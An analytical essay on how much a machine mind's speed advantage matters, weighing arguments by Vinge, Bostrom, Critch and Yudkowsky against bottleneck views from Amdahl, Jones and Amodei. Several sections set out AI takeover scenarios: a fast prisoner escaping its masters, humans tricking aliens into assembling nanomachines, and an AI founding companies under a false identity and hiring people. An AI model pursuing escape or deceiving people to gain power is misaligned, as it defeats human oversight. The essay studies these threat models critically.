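# Subjective time and the speed advantage of machine minds in planning, negotiation and control

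## What it means for a mind to run faster

Human brains all run at roughly the same speed, but a computer program that can do a person's thinking would run faster on faster hardware. Writers on the long-term future of AI have asked for decades what would happen if machines of about human ability thought ten, fifty or a thousand times as fast as the people around them. Some expect speed alone to give the machines a decisive advantage. Others answer that experiments, factories and human institutions would keep to their usual pace, which would limit how quickly the machines could get things done. Part of the disagreement arises because "faster" can mean several different things, so it helps to have a unit for measuring speed.

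*Subjective time* is the amount of thinking a mind gets done in a period, and its unit is the time a human would need for the same thinking. The *speed ratio*, written s, is the number of units of subjective time that a machine mind gets through per unit of calendar time:

subjective time = s × calendar time

At s = 1, the machine runs at human speed. At s = 50, it gets through a subjective year in 365 ÷ 50 = 7.3 days. Waits lengthen in subjective time by the same factor. A round trip across a computer network may take 100 milliseconds, which a person hardly notices. At s = 1,000, it lasts 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 subjective seconds.

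| Calendar time | Subjective time at s = 50 | Subjective time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Network round trip (100 milliseconds) | 5 seconds | 100 seconds |
| A colleague's reply after one minute | 50 minutes | 16.7 hours |
| A night of eight hours | 16.7 days | 11 months |
| One week | 50 weeks | 19 years |

These conversions count every hour of the calendar, but an employee may work only 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. A program that runs without a break at s = 50 does 8,400 hours of thinking in a week, more than four such working years.

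A single value of s also obscures how much relative speed varies by task. A pocket calculator is thousands of times faster than a person at long division but cannot draft a contract at all, so the ratio for a real system is always an average over some mix of tasks. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Mogensen (2025) raises a related worry about measuring amounts of conscious thought. He argues that the more two minds differ, the more comparing them resembles asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This difficulty nearly disappears for an emulated mind, a hypothetical software copy of a human brain, because the comparison is between a mind and its own copy. It remains for language models, and anyone measuring their speed must first choose the tasks.

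### The view from inside and the view from outside

Speed matters only in relation to something else. If everything sped up equally, nothing would change, as Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the economics and ethics of faster computing. He takes "speeding up" to mean that more events of one kind happen relative to events of another kind, or that one event now comes before another that it used to follow. A faster medical test is valuable because the diagnosis arrives before the disease turns serious. If the disease sped up by the same factor, the patient would gain nothing. Similarly, a machine at s = 50 has no speed advantage over another machine at s = 50, though both have one over every human they deal with.

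In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) imagined a society of virtual people, perhaps copies of human minds, living in a simulated world on computers that keep getting faster. If the extra computing power speeds up the people and their surroundings alike, they cannot notice the change from within the simulation, because their thoughts and the events around them advance together. They could notice it only by observing the real world, which would appear to slow down. The humans outside would seem slower to them but, Hutter adds, no dumber.

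For those humans, the virtual society speeds up. At first they may record its affairs and study them in slow motion, falling further behind, until their recording equipment can no longer keep up and they have only coarse statistics. Even at a modest ratio of s = 50, the minds can hold a conversation in one hour that would take a human fifty hours to listen to. The insiders could choose to speak slowly to the outsiders and pass on information as fast as a human can digest it, but the human brain sets that limit, so faster computers would not raise it.

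Hutter calls his scenario of limitless growth in computing power a caricature. A simpler analysis in the same paper, of an agent that observes its environment and acts on it, is more useful for ordinary cases. If the agent and environment speed up together, their interaction stays the same. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each action and less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, but observations come further apart in its subjective time. Hutter expects better decisions in this last case. He also suspects, with less confidence, that there is a limit to what any amount of thinking can extract from limited information.

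### Speed, number and quality

Someone who wants more thinking from an AI system can run it faster, run more copies of it, or replace it with a better one. People often treat these options as interchangeable.

*Serial speed* is how fast one chain of thought advances when each step needs the result of the step before. Adding copies raises *throughput*, the total work that all the copies do per unit of time, but doesn't change serial speed. One of Sandberg's examples is predicting the paths of three bodies that pull on one another by gravity. This generally requires calculating their positions one step at a time, since the positions at one o'clock depend on the positions at noon. If the calculation has a hundred steps and each takes a person an hour, a mind at s = 100 finishes in one hour. A hundred copies at s = 1 need a hundred hours, the same as one copy, because each step has to wait for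 the one before. If each copy instead has its own unrelated calculation of this length, the copies finish all hundred calculations in a hundred hours, the same time the fast mind takes to do them one after another.

Most work lies somewhere in between. Computer scientists describe a task by its total work, T, and its critical path, C, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Adding up N numbers takes one processor a time proportional to N. With N processors, the time grows only with log N, because they can add pairs of numbers simultaneously, then pairs of the results, and so on until one total is left (ten rounds for 1,024 numbers). But no number of processors can finish a task sooner than C allows. If a project has 1,000 hours of work and a critical path of 200 hours, copies working at human speed can make it at most five times faster, even if there are a million of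 them and they waste no time on coordination. One mind at s = 100 does the whole project in ten hours.

*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an everyday example. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one of them alone. The guide concludes that a single fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, since it can do the parts of the job in turn and has nobody to coordinate with, except that a group may contain people with different knowledge and approaches. Copies of one program would presumably bring much less of that variety than a group of people does. A claim that some collection of AI systems does "a century of work in a year" is therefore ambiguous, because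 it could describe either a hundred copies at human speed or one mind at s = 100, and these would finish very different things in that year.

Quality is harder to separate from speed. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. A dog at s = 1,000 would presumably still not learn algebra. In noughts and crosses, where a perfect strategy is easy to find, a faster player plays no better. In chess, a program that searches further ahead generally finds better moves, and extra speed keeps helping because perfect play would require a search to the end of the game, which is far beyond any real computer. Many AI methods also give better answers the longer they run. Hutter concludes that there is no clean boundary between speed and intelligence, and that seems right as far as results go. Extra speed can improve answers, by an amount that depends on the task and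 is sometimes zero.

### Bostrom's terms

Much of the later discussion uses Bostrom's vocabulary. A *speed superintelligence* is a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The definition sets no threshold for "much", and Bostrom's own examples run well beyond the ratios in the table above. He distinguishes it from two other kinds of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he thinks that any of the three could eventually build the others, so they could ultimately bring about the same things even though they differ in what they can do directly.

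Bostrom also classifies *takeoffs*, the transitions from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Sandberg summarises the criterion as how quickly the transition happens relative to human decision-making. A slow takeoff gives society ample time for a considered response. A moderate one leaves too little time for deep deliberation but enough to start plans prepared in advance. In a fast takeoff, events happen faster than people can make decisions.

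Takeoff speed is thus judged against human response time, measured in calendar time, and is distinct from the speed of a mind. Machines at s = 50 could take part in a slow takeoff if each improvement had to wait years for new factories. Machines at human speed could in principle produce a fast takeoff if they were numerous enough or much cleverer than people. The speed ratio does determine how much more subjective time the machines have. In a 30-day takeoff, people would have 30 days to react, while each machine running at s = 50 would have more than four subjective years.

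### Thinking done and time felt

Philosophers and psychologists generally use "subjective time" differently, to mean how long a stretch of time feels. A clearer name for that is *felt duration*. Mogensen distinguishes it from judged duration, a person's belief about how many minutes have passed, because someone can be wrong about the minutes without the experience being any different.

Even in humans, felt duration can change without a matching change in the speed of the mind. People in accidents often report that time slowed down. In *Subjective Duration*, Lee (2013) discusses an experiment by Stetson and colleagues, who had volunteers jump from a raised platform and, as they fell, watch a display that alternated slightly too fast for a person at rest to make out. If the fall had slowed their experience like a slow-motion film, they should have been able to make out the display. Their eyesight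 did not improve, but afterwards they judged their own jump to have lasted much longer than they would judge someone else's.

Lee himself argues that a stretch of experience has no built-in felt length. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. Any event seems to Slowly the way an event twice as long seems to Quickly. Both now suffer five minutes of pain at the same constant intensity. Lee finds no relevant difference between the pains themselves, even though Slowly may seem to suffer more, because the pains match moment by moment and last equally long by the clock. He holds that the stream of experience consists of brief self-contained units, with nothing beyond them that could have a felt length of its own. The pains differ in how long each seems to have lasted when its sufferer looks back. Lee grants that this sounds paradoxical and that most people, offered the choice, would take the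 pain that feels shorter.

Mogensen is more willing to accept that felt duration exists, but doubts that it matters in itself to how well a life goes. He considers two accounts of it. On one, time feels slow when thoughts run fast relative to outside events. On the other, experience comes in frames, like a film, and an event that fills more frames feels longer. He finds both plausible, but sees no reason on either account why a pain of fixed intensity and clock length should be worse because it feels longer. The strongest intuition against his view comes from imagining a computer that could replay a woman's entire mental life in under an hour or over decades. It would feel the same to her at either speed, and many people conclude that it must contain the same amount of good and bad. Mogensen replies that the same reasoning would make a constant pain of one second as bad as a constant pain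 of two seconds, since the two match instant for instant, yet the longer one is surely worse. A commenter on his summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, objected that slowing a computer's clock only lengthens the pauses between steps, and that such pauses should count no more than a spell of unconsciousness. Whether they should remains open, and the answer matters a good deal for weighing the welfare of digital minds.

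A fast mind's advantage in planning and control does not depend on how much time it feels pass. Suppose a computer runs an emulated engineer at s = 1,000, and she completes a subjective year of design work in under nine hours. She may feel a year go by, or an afternoon, or nothing at all. In each case the drawings are the same and are ready at the same hour, and a competitor who needs a week to respond is equally late. A chess program, which few people credit with any experience, still finds better moves when it has longer to search. The speed ratio measures how much thinking a mind has finished by a given moment, and a plan, or an attempt to stop one, depends on how much thinking goes into it and when that thinking is finished.

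## The view that speed alone would be decisive

Some writers on AI argue that a machine no smarter than a person could defeat humanity if it thought fast enough. It would have months or years of thinking time for each day that passed for humans, and people would react too late to its actions. Versions of this argument go back at least to the early 1990s. Most are thought experiments, and they differ on how much speed alone could achieve.

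### From Vinge's prisoner to Critch's video

The engineer Eric Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge (1993) disagreed in *Technological Singularity*. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes with only limited data access to the outside. Their masters think a million times more slowly than they do. He is sure that the readers could find a way to escape over some years of their own time. At that ratio, ten years of planning take a little over five minutes of the masters' time.

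Vinge calls this kind of mind, human in everything but its speed, "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking. He illustrates the difference by imagining a dog that thinks extremely fast and asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight. He evidently thinks it would not. He also notes that many speculations about superintelligence seem to assume the weak kind, but he thinks the strong kind is a better guide to the future. So he believes speed would be enough to escape confinement, but he expects the largest changes to come from minds of a different quality.

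Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity in the position of the fast prisoner. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and over decades people work out that the flickers, which arrive ten years apart, are frames of a picture from another universe. They become fairly certain that their own universe is a simulation on a computer there. The aliens who run it are so slow that three of their days equal half a billion human years, a ratio of about 60 billion. Humans study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and spend about a century solving the local equivalent of protein folding, which takes a twentieth of a second on the alien clock. They then send instructions to alien laboratories and trick someone into mixing vials that arrive by mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which let humans act in the alien world at a speed they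 find reasonable.

The story illustrates a speed advantage vividly, but it doesn't show how far the humans would have got with speed alone, because they are also more intelligent than the aliens. The humans have an average IQ of 140, while the aliens' Einsteins may only match human undergraduates. The narrator explains the victory by both differences: "we were smarter than them, and thought faster". The story's stated moral is about evidence: even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of what his senses told him.

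Bostrom's examples isolate speed better. In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom writes that the simplest speed superintelligence would be an emulated mind on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the mind running at 10,000 times human speed could watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. The figures for the thesis and the working day are about right, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed equal four and a half years of work, and eight hours at a million times equal 913 years. The teacup example is exaggerated, because a cup dropped from a height of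 one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which the mind would experience as 75 minutes.

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommended using a slow-motion video to explain the risks of AI. When he had used a story, listeners would think of a way for humanity to avoid that particular scenario and stop worrying until he told another. He therefore began with speed, which matters whether one AI system makes the decisions or a whole economy of them does. He said that transistors can switch about ten million times faster than brain cells can fire, so digital minds might eventually run ten million times faster than people. To those minds, humans would look as still as plants or rocks, and one calendar year would contain ten million subjective years. He then played a video of people on a station platform, slowed down by what he took to be around 100 times, and asked his listeners to imagine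 things turning out well for humanity under those conditions.

The video is from *Stainless*, a series by the photographer Adam Magyar. The American broadcaster PRI (2015) gives his filming speed as 1,300 frames per second, 54 times the usual 24. *A Photographer Who Tinkers With Time* (2014), an article in the science magazine Nautilus, reports that one full clip stretches about a dozen seconds to almost 11 minutes, a ratio of about 55. Critch's listeners therefore saw people slowed by roughly half as much as he said, and by far less than the factor of ten million in his argument, which would stretch the same dozen seconds to nearly four years.

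Critch estimated that he had tried the argument on about 30 people and shown the video to half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after he compared humans with plants, and those who watched the video seemed to spend considerably longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. This evidence is anecdotal. Critch judged the reactions himself, knew who had seen the video and did not say how he chose the viewers. The video also gave them half a minute to think, which may have helped regardless of what it showed. Even a careful experiment of this kind would measure only how people respond to a film, which would look the same whether or not machines ever outpaced humans. Critch himself says that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe, though he thinks it matters a great deal in many scenarios.

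In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use a machine-to-human speed ratio of 10,000 for existing computers. They also expect AI systems to go without sleep, copy themselves, share experiences and think better as well as faster. But they say strong superiority on only one or two of these dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and speed could be one of them.

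### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets the reasoning out in full. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Machines can think much faster than humans.
2. A mind with more time to think makes better plans.
3. Better plans bring more power over people and things.
4. Humans cannot respond before the machines' lead in power becomes decisive.

If all four hold, a machine of merely human ability could win a conflict with humanity because of its speed.

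Most of the explicit argument supports premise 1. Critch, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors with neurons. Bostrom makes a similar comparison and, according to *Superintelligence 5*, adds that the parts of a computer can communicate about two million times faster than neurons. Vinge argues instead from how hardware and software are likely to develop. He grants that someone might build a human-level mind on hardware weaker than a brain, and that this mind would be slow. But he expects the software to be the difficult part, with many false starts, while the hardware keeps improving. By the time somebody gets the software right, computers should be substantially more powerful than brains, and the owner could use the spare power to run the new mind faster.

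Vinge also comes closest to defending premise 2. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution in the real world. Humans can run through the possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects machines that run such simulations faster still to leave humans as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. His example of the dog shows the limit of this argument, since extra time helps only with problems a mind is able to think about. People can plan, so a human-level machine could too. But Bostrom's examples don't show how much better its plans would be if it had a hundred times as long to think, because they measure how much work is done, not how well a plan succeeds.

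Premise 3 is the step from thinking fast to being powerful. Critch assumes it when he asks his listeners to imagine machines making decisions and taking actions ten million times faster than people, since the comparison of transistors with brain cells concerns only the decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise, writing that "Even small intellectual advantages can translate into large practical advantages". They point to groups who dominated others through modest leads in science, technology and planning, such as the Spanish conquistadors. The example gives limited support to a claim about speed, because the conquistadors did not think faster than the Aztecs. They had steel weapons, horses and local allies, and they carried diseases that killed much of the population. A fast mind would begin with plans and still have to obtain the equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently see that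 this step needs its own argument, because their book has a chapter called "We'd Lose". According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter covers how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and how long it would need to develop a decisive technology.

People who discussed Critch's argument online suggested a less exotic route than vials in the mail. A fast AI could do small jobs over the internet for pay, found a company while posing as a boss who is always travelling, and hire an employee to meet people and do physical work. It could then repeat the process in other countries. At s = 1,000, one mind could alternate among a thousand phone calls and still give each caller a subjective second of thought for every second of conversation. It could also look up facts before each sentence and seem to answer at once. This is at least a mechanism that no single human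 could use. A critic of a related proposal, in which the AI rallies people to revolt, replied that mysterious appeals would give humans a chance to notice, and that the AI would still have to wait for people to think and act.

Premise 4 is mostly built into the examples. Vinge's masters do nothing during the five minutes that matter, and the aliens suspect nothing. Real organisations are slow too, but *Superintelligence 5* has an example that complicates the premise. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop in the American chain Target, an employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as any individual could. The company doesn't need to do any new thinking at that moment, because it worked out its procedures and put someone there to respond months or years before. Organisations can therefore act fast on what they foresaw, and premise 4 is more plausible for attacks that nobody prepared for.

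### Testing "ten million times faster"

The figure comes from dividing a rate for transistors by a rate for neurons. A modern processor runs through about a billion cycles per second, and a fast neuron fires about a hundred times per second:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000

Both rates are reasonable, but they measure different kinds of event. A neuron may combine signals from thousands of others before it fires, while a transistor only switches on or off. Multiplying two numbers takes thousands of transistors and often several clock cycles. We can't infer much about thinking speed from the ratio of the two rates until we know how many transistor switching events it takes to do the work of one neuron firing.

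Yudkowsky and Soares try to allow for this by supposing that the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, which cuts the ratio from ten million to 10,000. They say the thousand operations cover only the information that the spike carries, not the calculation that determines whether the neuron fires. Scientists have no agreed figure for that calculation, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further steps in sequence. If it needed another thousand, the ratio would fall to 5,000.

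The words "in a row" matter because a machine with enough circuits could do most of its operations at once, just as a thousand processors can add a thousand numbers in about ten rounds. Such a machine would not slow down much even if, as a common objection holds, imitating one neuron might take far more than a thousand operations. With too few circuits, it could lose most of its speed advantage. Suppose a machine has a speed advantage of 10,000 but can handle only ten million neurons at a time. A human brain has about 86 billion, so the machine needs 8,600 passes to do what the brain does in one, and its advantage shrinks to about 1.2.

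A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that real chips might be able to run AI models one or two million times faster than the brain, but only in purpose-built hardware. This would take about 2,400 times as much hardware as each running copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 was rumoured to use, and a human-level mind would probably require a much larger model. The commenter concluded that an AI that escaped onto ordinary computers would run so slowly that it would be "effectively dead".

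The comparison shows that physics allows thinking much faster than a human's, which is the point Yudkowsky and Soares say they are making. But a real machine's speed depends on its software and how much hardware its owner can afford, and clock rates are a poor guide to how fast today's AI systems think.

### The same cases at a hundred times human speed

A ratio of 100 requires much less capable hardware than a ratio of ten million. One reader who thought ten million excessive called 100 "totally plausible" and believed that most of Critch's argument would still work. The table shows how the examples change.

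| Example | As its author tells it | At s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The prisoner plans for ten years | 5 minutes pass outside | 5 weeks pass outside |
| The emulated mind writes a thesis | An afternoon | 17 days |
| The emulated mind does a millennium of work | One working day | About ten years |
| The digital minds have one calendar year | 10 million subjective years | 100 subjective years |
| The humans have three alien days | 500 million subjective years | 10 months |

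At a speedup of about 100 times, these scenarios are much less dramatic. A guard who looked in once a day would see the prisoner about 36 times during the ten subjective years of planning. The humans in *That Alien Message* would run out of time before they solved protein folding, which took them a century. To a machine mind, people would seem extremely slow rather than motionless like rocks, and they could still walk over and switch something off.

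The machine still has a very large advantage in preparation. During a one-hour meeting, it has 100 hours to consider its position. If an employee notices a problem and stops it within ten seconds, the machine has had about 17 minutes to think. If a government takes a month to agree on a response, the machine has had more than eight years. At this ratio, premise 4 is quite weak for dangers that one person can see and stop, but much stronger for those that a committee has to deal with.

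### Four days a year

A common objection to premise 3 is that a fast mind must still wait for others. One critic of Critch's argument accepted that AI systems would make decisions at least 100 times faster than humans, but denied that they would get things done 100 times faster. Drones would fly no faster, and any human helpers would work at their usual pace. The critic added that people could hide their plans by meeting somewhere without electronics.

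Another commenter compared the situation to a war, or a competition between two firms, in which one side gets only four days per year but has a very secure room in which to discuss its decisions. The room would hardly make up for the missing days. The commenter was responding to the point about hiding, but the comparison also applies to the point about waiting, because a side that must sometimes wait is still far better off than one that is absent for most of the year. The same commenter argued that the delays would create pressure to remove people, because AI systems that could work around humans would have an edge over those that waited, as would humans who delegated more of their decisions.

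The comparison is persuasive, but it overstates the fast side's advantage. At a ratio of 100, the slow side gets the equivalent of only 3.65 days of thinking in a year, but its factories, police and armies still work all year, at the same pace as any that the fast side controls. A fairer comparison would have two generals whose armies march at the same speed, where one can think all day and all night and the other gets 14 minutes of thought in every 24 hours.

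That is still a severe handicap when the situation changes every hour. In a long siege that depends mainly on food supplies, 14 minutes a day may be plenty, and the other general will spend most of the extra time reconsidering decisions that were already sound. The advantage of thinking a hundred times faster therefore depends on how often a conflict requires new decisions and how much the faster side can get done between them.

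## The view that the outside world sets the pace

A general who thinks a hundred times faster than the enemy still has to wait for soldiers to march. Several economists, and the head of at least one AI company, think much valuable work is like this. In their view, faster thought helps much less than the speed ratio suggests, because a project's pace comes to depend on its *bottlenecks*, the parts that do not speed up.

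### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to faster thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and runs s times as fast as before, the whole project speeds up by

gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

A 12-month project might consist of nine months of thinking and three months of waiting that cannot overlap, so p is 0.75. At s = 50, the thinking takes 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18 months, and the waiting still takes three. The project takes about 3.2 months in total, a gain of 3.8 times. Even an infinitely fast mind would need the three months of waiting, so the gain cannot exceed 12 ÷ 3 = 4.

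| Speed ratio | Time spent thinking | Whole project | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 12 months | 1 |
| 10 | 27 days | 3.9 months | 3.1 |
| 50 | 5.5 days | 3.2 months | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 hours | 3.0 months | 3.99 |

Most of the gain arrives by s = 10, and raising s from 10 to 1,000 saves less than four weeks. Shortening the waits helps much more. If the mind at s = 50 could halve them, the project would take 1.7 months and the gain would rise to 7.1.

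The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a similar limit into a model of research spending. In his main example, a third of the budget goes to machines and the rest to people, and the tasks depend on one another about as strongly as the parts of a computer do in Amdahl's law. If every machine became infinitely productive, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. Research would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because the machine tasks would no longer slow it down, and by another factor of 1.5 because the laboratory could spend the machines' third of the budget on people. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, leaving the rest to microscopes, particle accelerators and similar equipment, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

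The gain is much larger if AI also takes over human tasks. With infinitely productive machines, handing over a quarter of the researchers' tasks raises the gain to 4, and handing over 90 per cent raises it to 225. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development. As informal evidence of strong bottlenecks, he notes that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

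In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. These judgements are guesses, and they do not translate directly into a value for p. For instance, Epoch AI judged that planning a study takes more than reasoning, but a fast mind could presumably still do much of the planning quickly.

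### Amodei's limiting factors

The best-known version of this view comes from Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and expects a great deal from AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it equally wrong to expect such a system to transform the world within days and to expect it to add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, and he proposes asking in the same way what an extra unit of intelligence would add to a given task.

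He lists five things that can hold intelligence back. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and people respond at their own pace, and each experiment may depend on the last. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would have the same trouble. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Fourth, human constraints such as laws, habits and government behaviour can delay even a technology that works. Fifth, intelligence can't change physical laws.

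Amodei then applies the list to biology, his former field. He thinks more than half of all progress there comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. Scientists could often have made these discoveries earlier. For example, they had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He guesses powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

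It would be hard to get this result by speeding up each project. At s = 100, Amdahl's law allows a tenfold gain only if waiting made up no more than about 9 per cent of the original time, yet Amodei says that animal experiments can take months and human ones often take years. His estimate relies heavily on doing many projects at once. This also explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both mean progress at a hundred times the usual rate or more. More laboratories can raise the rate, but they can't fit many rounds of trial and correction into a single year.

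### Seeing and moving

Physical work has further limits that a fast mind cannot remove by thinking. Sandberg observes that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor. A camera that takes 50 times as many pictures per second collects a fiftieth of the light in each. If one point in an ordinary picture receives 10,000 particles of light, that number varies randomly by about 100, or 1 per cent. At 50 times the rate, the point receives 200 particles, and the variation is about 14, or 7 per cent. At 1,000 times the rate, it receives ten, and the variation is about three, or 30 per cent. The fast mind can add the pictures together, but then it gets a clear picture no sooner than a slow mind would.

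Actuators, such as motors, valves and robot arms, pose a different problem, because the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed. To make the same movement in a tenth of the time, an arm needs ten times the speed and a hundred times the energy. Delivering that energy in a tenth of the time takes a thousand times the power. An arm that kept up with a mind at s = 50 would need 125,000 times the power and joints that could withstand 2,500 times the force, so nobody will build a crane that fast. Small parts have less mass to move and less distance to cover, and Sandberg concludes that fast computing benefits small systems with strong signals more than large ones with weak and uncertain signals.

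Speed can still be decisive when a slow machine has a deadline. A car's airbag controller has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire the bag. Electronics could already do that in the early 1970s. The bag does not need to open any earlier, and according to Sandberg, faster electronics have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

### Adoption

Once a product works, people still have to decide to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguish four steps. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads. They argue that diffusion is slow where mistakes are dangerous.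 Hospital systems that predict sepsis have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. According to a summary in the magazine Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields.

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan reports that 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but that its use takes up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. He puts the increase in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is what we would get if AI saved a quarter of those hours. These figures describe an early stage of adoption, so they are weak evidence about how far adoption will eventually go.

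Narayanan compares AI adoption to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which took decades. A fast mind could draw up the new floor plan in minutes, but the owner would still have to trust it, find the money and retrain the staff. He adds that slow adoption holds back the technology itself, because AI systems will increasingly have to learn from being used.

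In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

In a contest between a fast party and a slow one, it also matters who has to accept fast minds before they can be used. A hospital must persuade doctors, patients and regulators, while a trading firm can use fast minds to trade on its own account without persuading any customers.

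### Writing code and releasing software

Software is a demanding test of the bottleneck view because programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow, and Jones counts software design among the fields that are nearly all thinking. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of when developers started using AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

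The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that carry out whole tasks alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
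| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between the stages, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that reaches a stage and the human effort spent there. At an elasticity of zero, extra code would be useless without extra effort, and above one, enough code could make up for almost any lack of effort. Their model implies that a stage that depends equally on code and effort would produce only 26 per cent more with unlimited code but no extra effort.

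They also looked at four marketplaces for applications. New applications became more common overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. Either the extra applications were poor or users needed longer to find them, and we can't tell which from the data.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so this was not a randomised experiment, although adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand. Lines of code can overstate the gain, because an AI system may write fifty lines where a person would write ten, so the fall from commits to releases is more informative. But the tools did nothing directly at the last two stages, so the study measures what happens when people keep those steps. It does not show how many releases there would be if AI took them over too.

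### Ways around the delay

Amodei expects that, over time, intelligence will make it possible to get around many of the limits he describes. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is a fair challenge to anyone who treats today's delays as fixed, though how far it succeeds depends on the kind of work.

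A fast mind can look for a different method. Sandberg's example is sorting a list. A program that sorts by comparing items cannot beat a known speed limit, but one that uses the fact that the items are whole numbers can avoid the comparisons. In medicine, Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, since small effects take large studies to detect. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Amodei notes that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. Redesign can remove a delay caused by the method, but not one that is part of what is being studied. To learn what a drug does to people after ten years, researchers have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

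Running experiments in parallel helps most when they are independent. Twenty drug candidates that each need a three-month test take five years to test one after another and three months side by side. When each result determines the next experiment, a laboratory can still save time by testing every possible combination at once. Suppose a project has three choices to make, with ten options for each, and a round of tests takes a month. Making one choice at a time takes 30 experiments over three months, while testing every combination takes 1,000 experiments in one month. With six choices, testing every combination would take a million experiments, so the method soon becomes impractical for anything that uses animals or expensive equipment.

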